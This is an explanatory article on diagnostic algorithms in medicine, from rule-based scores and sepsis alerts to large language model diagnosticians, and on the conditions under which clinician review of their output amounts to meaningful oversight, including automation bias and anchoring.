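# Automated medical diagnosis and the conditions for meaningful clinician oversight

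## How diagnostic algorithms work and what clinicians do with them

A diagnostic algorithm is software that takes patient data and returns a finding, a risk score, a diagnosis or a ranked list of diagnoses. Some do arithmetic that a doctor could do on paper. Others pick out tumours on scans, search the electronic health record for early signs of infection, or turn a description of a case into a diagnosis with reasons. In most hospitals and clinics, a clinician then sees the output and decides what to do, and health systems count on that review to catch the software's mistakes before they harm anyone. How well the review works depends partly on the clinician and partly on what the software returns, how often it is wrong, and whether it tends to miss disease or raise false alarms.

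### Where software enters a diagnosis

A 70-year-old woman might come to an emergency department with a cough and shortness of breath. The physician takes her history (when the symptoms began, what else hurts, which drugs she takes), examines her, and forms a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the findings so far. The list might include pneumonia, a clot in the lung and heart failure. Blood tests and a chest X-ray make some of these more likely and others less likely, until the physician is confident enough to decide whether to treat her, admit her, send her home or test further. These steps repeat as new findings come in. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) describe how physicians revise their hypotheses with each finding and adapt the next question to it. They criticize most tests of diagnostic software for presenting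 the whole case at once.

Software can be used at any of these points. A chat program may take the history, image software may mark the X-ray, and a language model may propose the differential. A score computed from the record may serve as a warning that the patient is getting worse. Most of these programs belong to one of four kinds.

The oldest diagnostic algorithms apply rules written by people. CURB-65, a score for patients already diagnosed with pneumonia, gives one point each for confusion, raised urea in the blood, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or more. Anyone can check the total by adding up the points again. A low total suggests treatment at home, and a high one suggests admission to hospital. Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues note in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (2026) that clinicians use the score routinely.

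In the 1970s researchers tried to take rules much further. MYCIN, an "expert system" from Stanford University, used several hundred if-then rules to identify the bacteria behind serious infections and choose an antibiotic. In a blinded evaluation in 1979, outside experts rated its drug choices for ten meningitis patients acceptable 65% of the time, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five Stanford specialists. Hospitals never used it routinely. Someone had to type in every finding, and experts had to write and maintain every rule. Researchers still test diagnostic programs on hard written cases, a practice that Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, trace to a paper by Ledley and Lusted more than 65 years ago.

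Developers train an image classifier on labeled examples instead of writing its criteria themselves. They gather thousands of scans or photographs, have experts label each one, and run a training procedure that adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. Given a new image, the network returns a score for each finding it covers. Aidoc's software checks CT scans this way for signs of bleeding in the brain or clots in the lungs, and moves suspicious scans up the radiologist's list. Other products grade mammograms, a use tested in the Swedish MASAI trial.

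Risk scores based on patient records use the vital signs, laboratory results, diagnoses and medications that hospitals already record. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, offers one for sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The Epic Sepsis Model recalculates each inpatient's score every 15 minutes and displays an alert when the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen.

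Large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text, are the newest and broadest kind of diagnostic algorithm. A classifier for lung clots covers only lung clots, whereas an LLM accepts almost any case description and returns a differential diagnosis with an argument for it. OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, have built an LLM assistant into primary care visits. Ferber and colleagues describe it as a safety net that offers suggestions while the clinician decides.

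### What happens to the output

Penda's assistant, the sepsis alert and the reordered scan list are all clinical decision support, software that advises a clinician who makes the decision. A few products are autonomous diagnostic systems, whose output takes effect without a clinician reviewing that case. A well-known example is LumineticsCore, which checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. Where a clinician is still involved in the decision, AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on health care quality, describes their role as moving from decision-maker to reviewer. The clinician now accepts, rejects or revises a diagnosis rather than producing it, whether the software has flagged a possible lung cancer on an X-ray or a patient at risk of sepsis.

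Clinicians see an algorithm's output at different points in their work. A radiologist may see the software's marks before reading the scan, during the reading, or only after forming an opinion. A sepsis alert interrupts a clinician who is probably busy with another patient. The absence of an alert is also a kind of output, since a clinician may take it to mean that nothing is wrong.

The usual measure of how widely these products have spread is the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List*, a public catalogue of the AI devices that the agency has authorised. The agency's news page, *CDRH New*, dates the latest update to 4 September 2026. The list now has 1,614 entries, according to both IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) and The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. FDA Law Blog's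 *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counted only 10 authorisations in the first ten years, starting in 1995, but 253 in 2024 alone. Radiology accounts for 76% of the entries, according to IntuitionLabs.

But the count is a poor guide to what clinicians use. A listed device may have few buyers, and the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA regulates only a subset of health care AI as medical devices. The Medical Futurist reports that no device on the list uses generative AI or an LLM. If so, the main public record of what regulators have authorised omits the kind of system with the most striking recent results.

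### Measuring how often the software is wrong

Most diagnostic tests are described by their sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients the test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears. A reviewing clinician also needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged patients who are sick. This value depends on how common the disease is.

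Suppose a hospital runs an algorithm with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity on 10,000 people, of whom 1% have the disease.

| | Sick | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Cleared | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged people are sick, or 15%. The healthy group is so much larger than the sick one that 5% of it swamps 90% of the other. In general,

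positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

In a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, 82% of the patients flagged by the same software will have it. A clinician in the first setting who dismisses a flag will be right about 85 times in 100, which is poor training for recognizing the 15 flags that are correct.

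Accuracy, the share of all outputs that are correct, can be badly misleading when the target is rare. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, gives the example of bone marrow smears, where the plasma cells used to diagnose myeloma (a blood cancer) may make up only 1 to 15% of all cells. If they make up 5%, a program that labels every cell "not a plasma cell" is 95% accurate but finds none of the plasma cells.

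Sensitivity also trades off against specificity. Most algorithms compute a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a patient is flagged. Lowering the threshold means the software misses fewer sick patients but flags more healthy ones. To compare algorithms without fixing a threshold, researchers report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

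Scores can be read as probabilities only if they are calibrated, which good ranking does not guarantee. Calibration means that among all the cases to which the software gives a 70% probability, about 70% should turn out to have the condition. Gitau notes that modern image networks tend towards overconfidence, and that the usual practice of reporting only the most likely label makes the problem worse. A cell that scores 52% for plasma cell and 48% for another type appears on the screen as a plasma cell. The reviewer does not see that the scores were nearly tied, although a second look would help most in such cases.

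### Why accuracy falls in a new hospital

All these figures describe performance on the patients in whom it was measured. At another hospital, the patients may be older or less ill, the scanners may come from another manufacturer, and staff may order tests at different times or record them under different names. Researchers call this dataset shift. A model is especially vulnerable to it when its predictions rely on local practices rather than biology. For example, if a hospital uses portable X-ray machines mainly for patients too ill to move, a model can learn to associate the look of a portable image with serious disease. That association does not hold in a hospital that uses the machines for everyone.

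The Epic Sepsis Model, which became the standard example, was available to hundreds of American hospitals before anyone outside the company had published a large test of it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published one in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, covering 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of them with sepsis. Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. At the alert level they examined, the model identified 33% of the patients with sepsis. It still raised alerts on 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those alerts were for patients with sepsis.

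Differences between the patients explain only part of the gap. The Michigan team also defined sepsis and timed its onset differently from Epic, so the two sets of figures measure somewhat different things. Epic disputed the result, and in 2022 it revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own data. The figures describe the model before that revision, but the episode is still a strong argument for local testing, because the hospital's clinicians could not have learned from the alerts alone that two-thirds of sepsis cases triggered no alert.

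### Who decides what the right diagnosis was

Every figure so far rests on the assumption that someone knows which patients were sick. Usually this is a panel of experts, or a doctor who entered a code in a discharge record. Gitau argues that such labels reflect a professional standard more than a fact of nature. Two experienced haematologists can disagree about a borderline cell without either having made a mistake, and when developers choose the label by majority vote, they remove that disagreement from the data.

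The problem also affects the most prominent recent results. Microsoft tested its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, partly on emergency records from a Boston hospital. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* reports that clinicians reviewed 71 of those cases and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13 (18%). If a similar share of the unreviewed records is wrong, both the software and the physicians were marked wrong for some correct answers and given credit for some incorrect ones. By contrast, a physician who rechecked 90 of the cases that Ferber and colleagues used agreed with every recorded diagnosis.

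Free-text diagnoses also require a grader to judge whether "bacterial endocarditis" matches a reference answer that names the bacterium. Nori and colleagues, who built the first version of Microsoft's test, used a second language model to grade answers on a five-point scale that physicians had written. A 4 means that the core disease is right, some detail is missing, and treatment would stay largely the same. A 3 means an error that would change the work-up or the prognosis. They counted 4 and above as correct. Physicians who regraded a sample mostly agreed with the automated grader, and when they disagreed, they usually found it too strict. A cutoff of 4 is sensible, but the headline percentage depends on it.

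Human graders also disagree with each other. In the emergency department part of the study by Brodeur and colleagues, two physicians gave the same lists of diagnoses identical scores only 54% of the time.

### What the algorithms achieve alone

Even with those cautions, the 2026 results are remarkable. Three research groups compared the diagnostic performance of software and physicians, with no clinician correcting the software.

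| System | Cases | Software correct | Physicians correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO | 304 difficult published cases | 83% | 36% |
| MAI-DxO | 325 emergency cases | 80% | 47% |
| o1 | 76 emergency patients, at triage | 67% | 55% and 50% |
| o1 | the same 76, at admission | 82% | 79% and 70% |
| MIRA | 311 simulated emergency visits | 88% | 78% and 71% |

MAI-DxO, whose results Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026, is an orchestrator, software that directs an existing LLM. In the 2025 version that Nori and colleagues describe, one model plays five physicians: one keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, one picks tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and one checks the others' work. The system starts with two or three sentences about the case and must request everything else from a "gatekeeper", another LLM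 that holds the file and releases only what a specific question or test would reveal. If the file lacks a test result, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible one. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) stresses that no real consultation took place.

The 47-point gap on the published cases should be discounted somewhat. The *New England Journal of Medicine* prints these cases because they are hard. The physicians were general practitioners and internists working alone with reference materials, while in practice such patients go to specialists or teams, as UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes. UA.News also reports that GPT-5 with a short, simple prompt scored 78.9% on the same cases, so most of the system's performance comes from the underlying model. It adds that the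 orchestrator made no significant difference on the emergency cases. Those cases cover only patients whom the hospital admitted and who had an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis, so they exclude people who leave an emergency department with no firm diagnosis.

Brodeur and colleagues ran a test closer to ordinary practice, using the records of 76 randomly selected patients at a Boston emergency department. They used each record as it stood at three points in care: triage, the emergency physician's assessment, and admission to a ward or intensive care. OpenAI's o1 model and two attending physicians each wrote a differential diagnosis from the same text. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing the source, which they could rarely guess. The model's lead was largest at triage, when the records contained the least information, and had shrunk to three points over the better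 of the two attending physicians by admission.

The task was to give a second opinion from written records. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, objected in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* to the phrase "emergency room decisions" in the press release, because nobody was managing a patient in real time. Brodeur and colleagues concede much of this. Emergency physicians focus on who needs treatment now and who needs a hospital bed, often before anyone has a diagnosis, and they can see and hear the patient. In a separate experiment on 20 teaching cases, the earlier o1-preview model did not list significantly more of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss than physicians did.

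The study's most quoted result is weaker evidence. On five cases about treatment and next steps, o1-preview scored a median of 89%, compared with 34% for physicians. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd points out that the scoring adds up credit over 22 items and subtracts nothing for wrong or needless tests. This favors a program that lists everything over a physician who answers briefly. The objection does not apply to the emergency department results, which graders scored on a different scale.

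Ferber and colleagues built MIRA, a system that acts inside a simulated health record. It questions a simulated patient (an LLM that answers from a real patient's notes), orders tests, reaches a diagnosis, prescribes and admits. It was right in 87.8% of 311 cases, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified physicians and 71.1% for a group of six that included four residents. On the full set of 574 cases it was right in 88.9%, but its accuracy varied widely by condition (98.6% for appendicitis, 72.4% for pneumonia).

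Two features of the design probably inflate MIRA's results. All the patients had one of eight conditions, and the researchers kept only hospital stays in which the emergency department's admission diagnosis matched the one at discharge. That excludes the patients whom the first doctors misdiagnosed, for whom a better diagnostician would matter most. The interface also offered no ready-made panels such as a full blood count, so users had to select each blood value separately. The board-certified physicians requested 28% of the blood values in the original records, and MIRA requested 51%. Some of MIRA's advantage may come from physicians requesting fewer values because selecting them one by one was tedious. Ferber and colleagues add that the underlying model could have been trained on these records, since credentialed researchers can download them.

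Google's AMIE is a different case because its main result concerns what to do after the diagnosis. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026), AMIE and 21 primary care physicians held text-chat consultations with actors who played patients, in 100 scenarios of three visits each. Specialists judged AMIE's overall plan appropriate in 95% of first visits and 98% of third visits, compared with 72% and 81% for the physicians. On a separate multiple-choice test about medicines, AMIE had access to reference sources and answered 74% of the easier questions and 58% of the harder ones correctly, so a fluent plan can still contain a drug error. Inc. Russia reports that in October 2026 Google published a study in *The Lancet*, with a Beth Israel medical centre, in which AMIE took part in real urgent-care visits while physicians watched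 the exchange live.

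## What makes clinician oversight meaningful

Human oversight means arrangements by which people can detect, correct or stop an algorithm's errors before or after they affect patients. Physicians who watch an AI consultation live, as in Google's urgent-care study, are overseeing the software. A radiologist who signs a stack of machine-written reports at the end of a shift may or may not be, depending on whether the signature is part of such an arrangement. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) add in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that oversight is deliberate, meaning that someone has the job of monitoring the system and intervening when it creates a risk. They judge oversight by whether harms become rarer or less severe, which nobody can determine from an organization chart.

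### Signatures, second opinions and liability

A clinician's signature on an automated diagnosis shows that the output reached her, but not that she could have spotted an error or that doing so would have changed the treatment. *Beyond Automation* (2026), a paper on medical responsibility, warns that a human can formally remain in the loop while the machine leads in practice, because clinicians lack the time, authority or information to challenge it. One way to test a sign-off is to suppose that the software was wrong. If the patient would still have been treated according to its output, the sign-off was only a formality.

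Oversight requires judging the software's output and having the power to change what happens next, whereas a second opinion is another judgment about the patient. When the Boston physicians and OpenAI's o1 diagnosed the same emergency patients, neither was overseeing the other. Independent readings become part of oversight only if someone compares them and settles the disagreements.

Legal responsibility is also separate, because a court can hold a clinician liable for an outcome she had no real means of preventing. Gaube and colleagues consider responsibility without the ability to prevent harm the most serious failure of badly designed oversight. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026) argues that practice is already moving this way, with responsibility for the safety of AI passing from developers to doctors.

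### In, on and out of the loop

Most discussions sort oversight by where the human is relative to a "loop". A clinician in the loop approves each output before it takes effect. A clinician on the loop watches and can intervene, but the software carries on if she does nothing. With humans out of the loop, nobody reviews individual cases.

The guardrailed version of Google's AMIE, described below, keeps a physician in the loop. Mo, a chat program from the telehealth platform Alan Health, is closer to having a physician on the loop, because a general practitioner must rate each of its replies within 15 minutes and can edit them or take over the conversation. LumineticsCore, the autonomous retinal screening system, leaves the clinician out of the loop.

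Many products do not fit a single label. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (2026) describes a prostate MRI tool that sends uncertain scans to manual review, so a radiologist may be in the loop for one patient and out of it for the next. Alerts also divide patients this way, though less visibly. A clinician who answers a sepsis alert is in the loop for that patient, but nobody reviews the cases where the software gave no alert, including the many sepsis patients whom the Epic model missed at Michigan.

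Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would drop the "in the loop" metaphor for most decision systems. They trace it to engineering diagrams of remotely operated machines, where the operator is part of a circuit in which sensors send information to a controller and the controller sends instructions back. In everyday speech, keeping a colleague "in the loop" means only keeping her informed, usually on the understanding that she need not act. Wilson and colleagues think the phrase lets vendors benefit from the engineering meaning while providing only what the everyday one describes, and they call this "humanwashing", after greenwashing. They would rather ask who is involved, what those people can see, when they can intervene, and whether the intervention has any effect. The loop labels are still a convenient shorthand for who acts by default, but a patient can learn very little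 from them about whether an error would be caught.

### One patient or the whole record

A radiologist who corrects a report fixes one error. Someone has to review many of the software's outputs together to discover that it makes the same error every week.

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into layers. One of their examples is software that looks for bleeding on head CT scans. In the real-time layer, the radiologist reviews the regions the software flags and corrects the report before harm occurs. In the systemic layer, a senior radiologist audits past diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a change in performance over time. People in this layer can have the software retrained, change the workflow, or restrict the software's use to certain patients. A compliance layer is for enforcing legal and contractual duties. One person can work in several layers, as when a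 radiologist overrides an output and also reports that she has seen the same mistake before.

Clinicians cannot do all of the oversight themselves. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* (2026) notes that an endoscopist cannot inspect the training data, modify updates or detect drift independently. The review also states that clinicians should be able to work safely when the software is unavailable, a condition that most definitions of oversight leave out.

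### Three accounts of the conditions

*Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, a literature review, found no consistent picture of which conditions are essential for meaningful oversight. Three accounts are worth comparing because they have different starting points: patient safety, risk management and the philosophy of responsibility.

The most practical set of conditions comes from Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen, in a 2026 commentary in *npj Digital Medicine*. According to the summary in Duke Health's *Comment*, clinicians must know the system, have time to judge its output, have the authority to dispute its advice, and be able to intervene in practice. Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, restates these conditions in more general terms and replaces time with "cognitive space". This is a useful correction because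 extra time is of little use to a clinician who is constantly interrupted.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk, and ask what a person must have in order to do that. They arrive at four conditions:

- Causal power: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
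- Epistemic access: she knows enough about her situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it.
- Self-control: she can decide on any of the available actions and follow through. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that attention wanders.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to the other interests at stake.

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk, so effective oversight is moral responsibility plus the right intentions. They caution against reading this as a legal definition. Their account does explain why blaming a powerless reviewer seems unjust, since it implies that she was not morally responsible, whatever her contract says. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough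 in a given setting, such as a hospital.

The philosophical account of meaningful human control came out of the debate over autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) adapts a theory of when people are responsible for their own actions and sets two conditions for such control.

The first, tracking, requires that the system, including the people and procedures around the software, respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. If a frail patient has decided against further treatment, for example, a suspicious nodule may no longer justify a biopsy, and a workflow that books one anyway is not tracking the relevant reasons. A system can also fail by responding to the wrong facts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that told wolves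 from huskies by the snow in the background. The portable X-ray machines described earlier could mislead a diagnostic model in the same way.

Tracing, their other condition, requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold her to account for those effects. She need not be the operator or be present when the decision is made.

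| What has to hold | Van de Sande and colleagues | Sterz and colleagues | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone can recognize a problem | Knowledge, time | Epistemic access | Tracing: someone understands the system and its effects |
| What happens can change as a result | Authority, practical ability to intervene | Causal power | Tracking: the system responds to relevant human reasons |
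| Someone is able and willing to do the job | Not listed separately | Self-control, fitting intentions | Tracing: someone accepts that she will answer for the effects |

The accounts agree on the top two rows. Someone must be in a position to recognize that something is wrong, and the patient's care must be able to change as a result. They differ on motivation, which the clinical list covers least. Sterz and colleagues point to role conflict, which arises when the person overseeing a system also uses it to do her own work, as nearly every clinician with a diagnostic tool does. A radiologist with a long list of unread scans has good reasons, unrelated to reducing risk, to accept the software's answers quickly.

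### Four reviewers who cannot do the job

Cases in which only one condition fails make the differences easier to see.

An experienced radiologist may have the scan, the software's marks and full power to change the report, but only 15 seconds to review the case. Van de Sande and colleagues would say that she lacks time. Sterz and colleagues would say that the shortage mainly damages her epistemic access, because she cannot take in the evidence in front of her. Van de Sande and colleagues' clinical list is more useful here because it includes time, which a hospital can fix. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) studied a similar case outside medicine. They gave people 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

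A junior doctor might see a fracture that the software missed, in a department where only a consultant may depart from the software's report and no consultant is available. She has the knowledge and time to correct the report, but not the authority. Sterz and colleagues would call any "disagree" button on her screen a pseudo-option if the department ignores what she enters.

Even senior clinicians who are free to override diagnostic software may be discouraged from doing so. Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst after the software has flagged it as probably cancer. If she disagrees with the software, she must document her reasons, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy, and she may be liable for the delay if the software turns out to be right. If she goes along with it, she avoids these burdens, but the patient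 may have a needless procedure. Sterz and colleagues distinguish pseudo-options from real options that are merely unattractive, and overriding the software is a real option here. They also suggest that people who must file a report after every override may stop overriding. A hospital that wants to know whether its clinicians have authority should look at how much extra work and legal risk they take on when they use it.

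A cardiologist may have the expertise, authority and time to review an algorithm's output, but if she receives only a heart failure score of 0.82, she has no evidence to check it against and can only accept it or guess. She needs at least the patient's record and test results. Whether she also needs the algorithm's reasons is a separate question.

A clinician's review can come too late to prevent harm. Suppose software reads a stroke patient's CT scan as free of bleeding, the emergency team injects a clot-dissolving drug, and an hour later a radiologist opens the scan and finds a bleed. She has the knowledge, time and standing to correct the report, but the drug has already been given. For this patient she lacks causal power, although the team can still treat the complication. Her finding may also protect other patients if it reaches someone who can change how the software is used.

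The philosophical account can lead to a different conclusion here, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require control to be close in time to the action. If the stroke team had studied the software, knew how often it missed a bleed, and had accepted that risk because waiting for a radiologist would prevent more patients from recovering, the system might still be under meaningful human control. That seems right as an account of who is answerable, but it also means that a system can be under "meaningful control" even when nobody will catch its individual errors in time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that control is necessary for a morally good system but does not guarantee one.

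### A workflow that waits for the physician

Google's guardrailed version of AMIE addresses the problem of late review: it is designed to withhold the diagnosis from the patient until a physician has made a decision about the case. AMIE questions the patient by text chat but may not offer a diagnosis or individual advice. A separate guardrail program checks every reply before it is sent and rewrites any that contain such advice. When the questioning ends, AMIE writes a structured note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care physician later reviews the note and draft alongside the full transcript, edits what she wants, and either authorizes the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

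Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues tested the arrangement in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. Early-career primary care physicians and a mixed group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants also took histories, under the same restrictions as the software. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the notes without knowing whether software or a person had written them.

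The reviewers accepted the software's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. Reviewing took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. According to an automated grader, the software's leading diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of cases, compared with 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3% for the early-career physicians. Independent raters found no case in which the software had definitely violated the guardrail against giving medical advice, though they had some doubt about 10% of the conversations.

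The physicians' edits made the software's diagnoses slightly worse overall, improving them in only 4 of the 60 scenarios and worsening them in 13. When the physicians edited notes written by early-career physicians, they improved the diagnosis in 12 scenarios. They consistently corrected details that the software had invented, so they were reading the notes.

Such review may still be useful. Some physicians edited with billing or the next clinician in mind, and the independent raters may have marked them down for it. In interviews, reviewers complained that they had no flexible way to contact the patient or escalate care, which limited their ability to intervene. They also saw the proposed diagnosis before committing to their own, and Sterz and colleagues warn that this tends to pull a reviewer's judgment towards the suggestion. Most importantly, the blinding removed one of van de Sande's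 four conditions, knowledge of the system, although the experiment did give physicians authority and involve them at the right time. Physicians who did not know they were reviewing software could not use what they knew about how it goes wrong.

### Errors that no single reviewer can see

A reviewer who had everything on van de Sande's list would still miss some harms, according to a viewpoint by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in June 2026 and excerpted in Pakenham-Walsh (2026). They argue that the usual model of oversight assumes one neutral reviewer looking at one case, and that such a reviewer will miss harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once.

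A single clinician may see too few patients from a small group to notice that diagnostic software works poorly for them. Suppose software detects 90% of cases of a disease overall but only 60% in a group that makes up 2% of patients with the disease. A clinician who sees 200 patients with the disease a year will see about four from that group, and the software will miss one or two of them, too few to distinguish from bad luck. A hospital network that pools 10,000 cases will have 200 from the group, and the software will miss 80 of them instead of the 20 expected from its overall detection rate. If the group is, say, older women from one ethnic minority, separate audits by age, sex and ethnicity may each look acceptable, and only an audit of the combination will reveal the problem.

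The objection depends on reviewers missing a fair number of errors, because a clinician who corrected every error would protect the group without ever noticing the pattern. Reviewers are likely to miss errors in the kinds of patients they too have rarely seen. Abulibdeh and colleagues add that time pressure and automation bias (the tendency to follow automated advice against other evidence) often reduce oversight to cursory approval. They consider oversight structurally unrealistic in poorer countries where clinicians have very large patient loads.

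Green (2021) goes further and argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* surveys 41 policy documents on algorithms in settings such as courts, policing and welfare. The policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but Green finds that the vast majority of the research contradicts this. He concludes that if human checks do not work, rules that permit an algorithm only if a human checks it let agencies use faulty tools and let vendors and managers blame junior staff.

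His argument applies only partly to medicine. A clinician can often examine the patient or order another test, while a judge with a risk score cannot check whether the defendant will reoffend. The FDA also reviews some diagnostic software before hospitals can buy it. But the incentive he describes exists in any hospital that approves a weak product because a doctor will look at the results. The sepsis model at Michigan is a fair example of the problems that can go unnoticed when a hospital relies on that review.

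Green also uses "human oversight" narrowly, to mean human judgment when an algorithm produces a particular output. His alternative, "institutional oversight", fits the wider definition used here. Under it, an agency would have to give a written justification for the algorithm, with evidence that the proposed human checks work, and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the justification. The dispute is therefore about where to focus oversight, and few critics would remove people altogether.

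### What design and governance can carry

The usual reply accepts much of this criticism and gives the clinician a smaller job. W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that current oversight relies too heavily on individual clinicians to review each recommendation, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). AMIA, the American Medical Informatics Association, has worked a similar view into a policy proposal. AMIA's *Proposed Policy Positions* (2026) replace the single loop with four:

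- In the design loop, clinicians and patients help to build and refine the software.
- In the clinical loop, a clinician accepts, modifies or overrides an output.
- In the governance loop, an institution decides what to deploy and what evidence to demand.
- In the learning loop, named people monitor performance, audit accuracy and equity, and manage updates.

This answers part of the group-level objection, because an audit in the learning loop can find the 80 missed patients and a governance committee can stop the software being used for that group. AMIA also asks for drug-style labels that list indications and contraindications. These would give clinicians some of the knowledge that van de Sande and colleagues want them to have about the system.

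Software design can also reduce the number of cases clinicians must review. Sterz and colleagues describe software that returns a set of possible answers, designed to include the correct one with at least a chosen probability. A case proceeds automatically if the set contains only one answer; otherwise, a human chooses from the set. On certain tasks, people restricted to such a set decided more accurately. However, nobody reviews the cases in which the software returns a single wrong answer, so the audit has to find them.

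AMIA's positions are proposals, presented without evidence that hospitals with four loops harm fewer patients. Dividing oversight among several people also creates a new way for it to fail. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers know its limits but assume that the commanders will allow for them, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. All of them are conscientious, but no single person both understands the weapon and expects to answer for it. A developer, a hospital committee and a clinician could end up in the same position with a diagnostic algorithm. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* (2026) proposes that institutions specify who reviews an output, when, with what information and with what power to reverse the decision. A hospital that cannot specify these things for a product does not yet have oversight of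 it, even if clinicians sign its reports.

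## Do clinicians catch the algorithm's errors?

Even if a hospital gives its reviewers time, authority and the full patient record, wrong outputs will reach patients if the reviewers do not notice them. Researchers usually test this by showing clinicians outputs known to be wrong and counting how many they correct. In most of these experiments, clinicians failed to correct a large share of the errors, including some they would probably have avoided without the software. How often this happens in hospitals is much less certain.

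### Automation bias, anchoring and justified trust

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to rely on the absence of an alert, against evidence one has or could get. Researchers first described it in aviation. It leads to errors of commission, in which a clinician acts on wrong advice, such as by ordering a biopsy of an obvious cyst because the software labeled it a cancer. It also leads to errors of omission, in which a clinician misses something because the software did not flag it, such as early sepsis, and may never find out.

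A clinician can follow wrong advice without being biased. If software is right 98 times in 100, and she has no other evidence and can't get any in time, she is right to trust it, even though she will be wrong in two cases out of 100. She is biased if she discounts evidence she already has or doesn't look for evidence within reach. A single mistake in practice rarely shows whether the clinician was biased. Experimenters get around this problem by giving participants the scan or case description, which contains the evidence for the right answer.

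Anchoring is a related effect, in which a judgment stays too close to the first number or idea a person meets, whatever its source. Suppose a pathologist would have put the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample at 40%, sees the software's estimate of 20%, and writes down 30%. She has not adopted the software's answer, but it has moved hers. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, describe a standard measure of this pull:

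weight of advice = (final estimate − own first estimate) ÷ (advice − own first estimate).

Here the weight is (30 − 40) ÷ (20 − 40), or 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 would mean she adopted it. A weight of 0.5 need not be a mistake. Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that moving about halfway is sensible when the advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate, and that people typically move only about 30% of the way.

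Some researchers use "anchoring" more strictly. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* proposes testing for it with cues irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as telling a doctor that this is the 47th patient of the day. A suggested diagnosis also gives the doctor a hypothesis, and she may then look for evidence that fits it. By that standard, experiments with diagnostic software cannot isolate anchoring, because the output is always about the diagnosis.

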